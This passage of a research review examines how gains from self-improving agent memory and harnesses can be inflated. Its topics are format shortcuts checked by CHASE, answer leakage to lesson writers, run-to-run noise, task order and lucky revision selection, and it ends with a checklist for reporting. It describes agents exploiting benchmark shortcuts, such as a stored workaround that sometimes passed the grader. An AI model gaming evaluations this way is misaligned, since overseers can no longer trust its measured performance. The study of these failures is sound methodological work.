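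A change of format is a fair test only if the task stays the same, so CHASE runs automatic checks on each change and rejects it if any check fails. The question, correct answer, supporting evidence and scoring must not change, and only details that aren't needed to solve the task may be affected. Deciding which details are needed still takes judgment. For example, Zhu and colleagues count keeping track of units as part of the task, but not the unit's usual position in the file.

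If a change passes, CHASE measures the loss of gain again on fresh tasks. A confirmed change goes into an archive, and later harnesses must keep most of their gain under every change in it. In the OfficeQA experiment, a harness could lose at most five points. The first improved harness gained 8.2 points in the original format but did 5.1 points worse than the initial harness after the Challenger changed the layout of the search results. CHASE rejected it, found no acceptable replacement in the second round, and accepted a harness with a smaller gain of 4.1 points in the third.

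The researchers also tested CHASE on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a benchmark of difficult software tasks. They kept 21 tasks for the final test and ran each harness five times on each, for 105 attempts per harness. The changed format presents the problem descriptions differently and reorders the fields in the tools' output.

| Harness | Passed, original format | Passed, changed format | Gain, original format | Gain, changed format |
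|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 59 | 60 | – | – |
| HarnessEvolve | 68 | 64 | 8.57 points | 3.81 points |
| CHASE | 71 | 71 | 11.43 points | 10.48 points |

When the format changed, HarnessEvolve lost more than half of its gain, while CHASE kept 10.48 of its 11.43 points. HarnessEvolve's loss, however, reflects only a few attempts, as it passed four fewer and the initial harness passed one more. With only 21 tasks, the 95% interval for CHASE's gain in the original format runs from 1.9 to 22.9 points. The comparison also favors CHASE, because CHASE had already used this format change to select its harness, though on other tasks.

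Zhu and colleagues prove a bound on how much of a gain can depend on shortcuts, but 21 tasks are far too few for the bound to be informative. At 95% confidence, with one archived change, the allowance for sampling error alone is about 129 percentage points. Reducing that allowance to 10 points would take roughly 3,500 tasks. The bound also assumes that the archived changes together remove every shortcut, which nobody can verify on a real benchmark.

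CHASE does not detect ordinary answer leakage. A stored answer to a training task does not help on the final tasks in either format, so it does not reduce the gain. Only the comparison between training and held-out tasks can reveal this leakage.

### A test that found no effect

Seeing answers does not always inflate a score. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes a model that reviews an assistant's conversation with a user, with a page of notes to consult, and corrects misunderstandings before the assistant's next reply. In one experiment, the lesson writer wrote these notes from 5 to 20 other problems in the test set, with access to their reference answers. The researchers compared results on the same problems with these notes and with an empty page. The difference was 0.0 points on both the 15 database problems and the 14 mathematics problems.

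This directly tests the effect of exposure to answers, which few studies of agent memory do. It is evidence that a lesson writer with access to an answer key does not necessarily inflate the result. The instructions may have helped by forbidding solutions, code snippets and rules specific to one problem.

The samples are small, though. Even if the notes changed none of the results on the 15 database problems, the true share of problems that they turn from failures into successes could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. A difference of zero could also mean that the notes helped on some problems and caused failures on as many others.

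The notes may also have had little effect at all. In a separate test on database problems, with a different model, accuracy across four learning orders averaged 28.0% with notes and 36.0% without. Notes that did not help as lessons were unlikely to help by leaking answers. The answers also came from other problems, so they could have helped only if some of those problems were closely related to the one being solved. The experiment did not test agents on the same problem twice.

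### Run-to-run noise and task order

Learning adds randomness that ordinary tests do not have, because a chance event early in a run affects what the lesson writer stores, which affects later attempts and the lessons drawn from them. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank three times each on three sets of web tasks to measure this effect. Results varied more with memory than without it in 17 of 24 comparisons. On WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks, the best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart without memory and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank.

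In one case, the map site sometimes failed to load, so the agent estimated a distance with a formula for points on a sphere. The estimate was occasionally close enough to pass, and the lesson writer stored the method. The earlier in a run the lesson writer stored it, the more often the agent used the formula on later tasks.

Across all of WebArena, ReasoningBank raised the average success rate by 1.5 points, from 54.8% to 56.3%. With three runs per condition, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). On the GitLab tasks alone, a gain of up to about 4.5 points would be within two standard errors of zero.

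The order of the tasks mattered more. WebArena's usual order begins with easier tasks, and the agent's success rate without memory falls from around 75% at the start to below 40% after about 150 tasks. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank lowered success by an average of 4.5 points instead of raising it, which a single run in the usual order would not have shown.

Shuffling does not remove sibling tasks from the stream, so the result does not show how much they contributed to the original gain. In a part of the study that bears more directly on leakage, the researchers took one shuffled order and gave ReasoningBank's lesson writer the grading rules, including the expected answers, along with error messages from the websites and clearer instructions. Success rose from 49.8% to 52.7%, but even with the answers and the other help, the agent did worse with memory than without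 it (54.8%).

Noise can also look like overfitting, because a system that keeps its best-scoring version may be keeping a lucky one. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains*, examined this in systems that revise how an agent stores and retrieves past conversations. They re-evaluated unchanged versions to see how much the scores varied, then compared that variation with the gains that had led each system to accept a revision. Depending on the system, 50% to 96% of the accepted revisions had gains no larger than this noise.

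Two of the systems, MemPro and GEPA, chose revisions by their score on a tenth of the LoCoMo questions. Over four runs, MemPro gained an average of 16.2 points on those questions but only 3.8 on the rest. GEPA gained 5.7 points on those questions and 0.2 on the rest. Fitting the revisions to the questions and selecting lucky scores could both produce such gaps, even if the memory contained no answers. Subtracting the held-out gain from the training gain therefore gives the combined effect of leakage, other overfitting and luck.

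Fang and colleagues recommend evaluating each version more than once and counting the questions it fixes and breaks:

change in accuracy = (questions fixed − questions broken) / all questions

When the researchers reran an unchanged version of MemPro's memory, the results changed on 8.7% of the questions. Without that figure, a reader might mistake ordinary variation for questions that a revision had fixed. The researchers also added repeated evaluation, a rule based on these counts, and extra rounds to repair what a revision had broken. With these additions, MemPro's held-out accuracy rose by about three to five points, and runs differed much less.

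### What a report has to state

A gain can be interpreted only if the report includes the following facts:

- What the lesson writer saw for each set of tasks: full answers, test output, pass or fail, average scores or nothing. This includes anything that people learned from the results before they edited the memory.
- Which tasks produced the final score. SKILLREVISE's main score, for example, comes from the same tasks that it used to revise its skills.
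- How the researchers separated related tasks. ZhuLong-SE's split keeps each task in one set but may put its siblings in another.
- Whether the memory was frozen during the final test, and how often earlier scores on those tasks had influenced a choice.
- The score with an empty memory and the same number of attempts and model calls.
- The number of separate learning runs, the order of the tasks and the spread of the results.
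- The number of tasks, and how many the memory fixed and broke.
- Which shortcuts the researchers looked for, who decided what counted as one, and the score after disabling them.

"Memory raised the score from 50% to 61%" leaves out almost all of this. A more useful report might read as follows (the figures are invented):

The lesson writer saw full answers to 60 training tasks and nothing about the 200 held-out tasks, which came from other templates. Over five learning runs, each in a different random order, the agent scored between 58% and 64% on the held-out tasks with the frozen memories. With an empty memory and the same number of attempts, it scored between 49% and 52%. On average, the agent solved 30 held-out tasks with the memory that it failed without it, and failed 9 that it solved without it. When we deleted the entries that contained training answers, the training score fell by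 nine points and the held-out score by less than one.

A reader could tell from this that leaked answers added about nine points to the training score and almost nothing to the held-out score. The reader would still not know whether the remaining held-out gain depended on a shortcut shared by all 260 tasks, because these researchers did not change the format.
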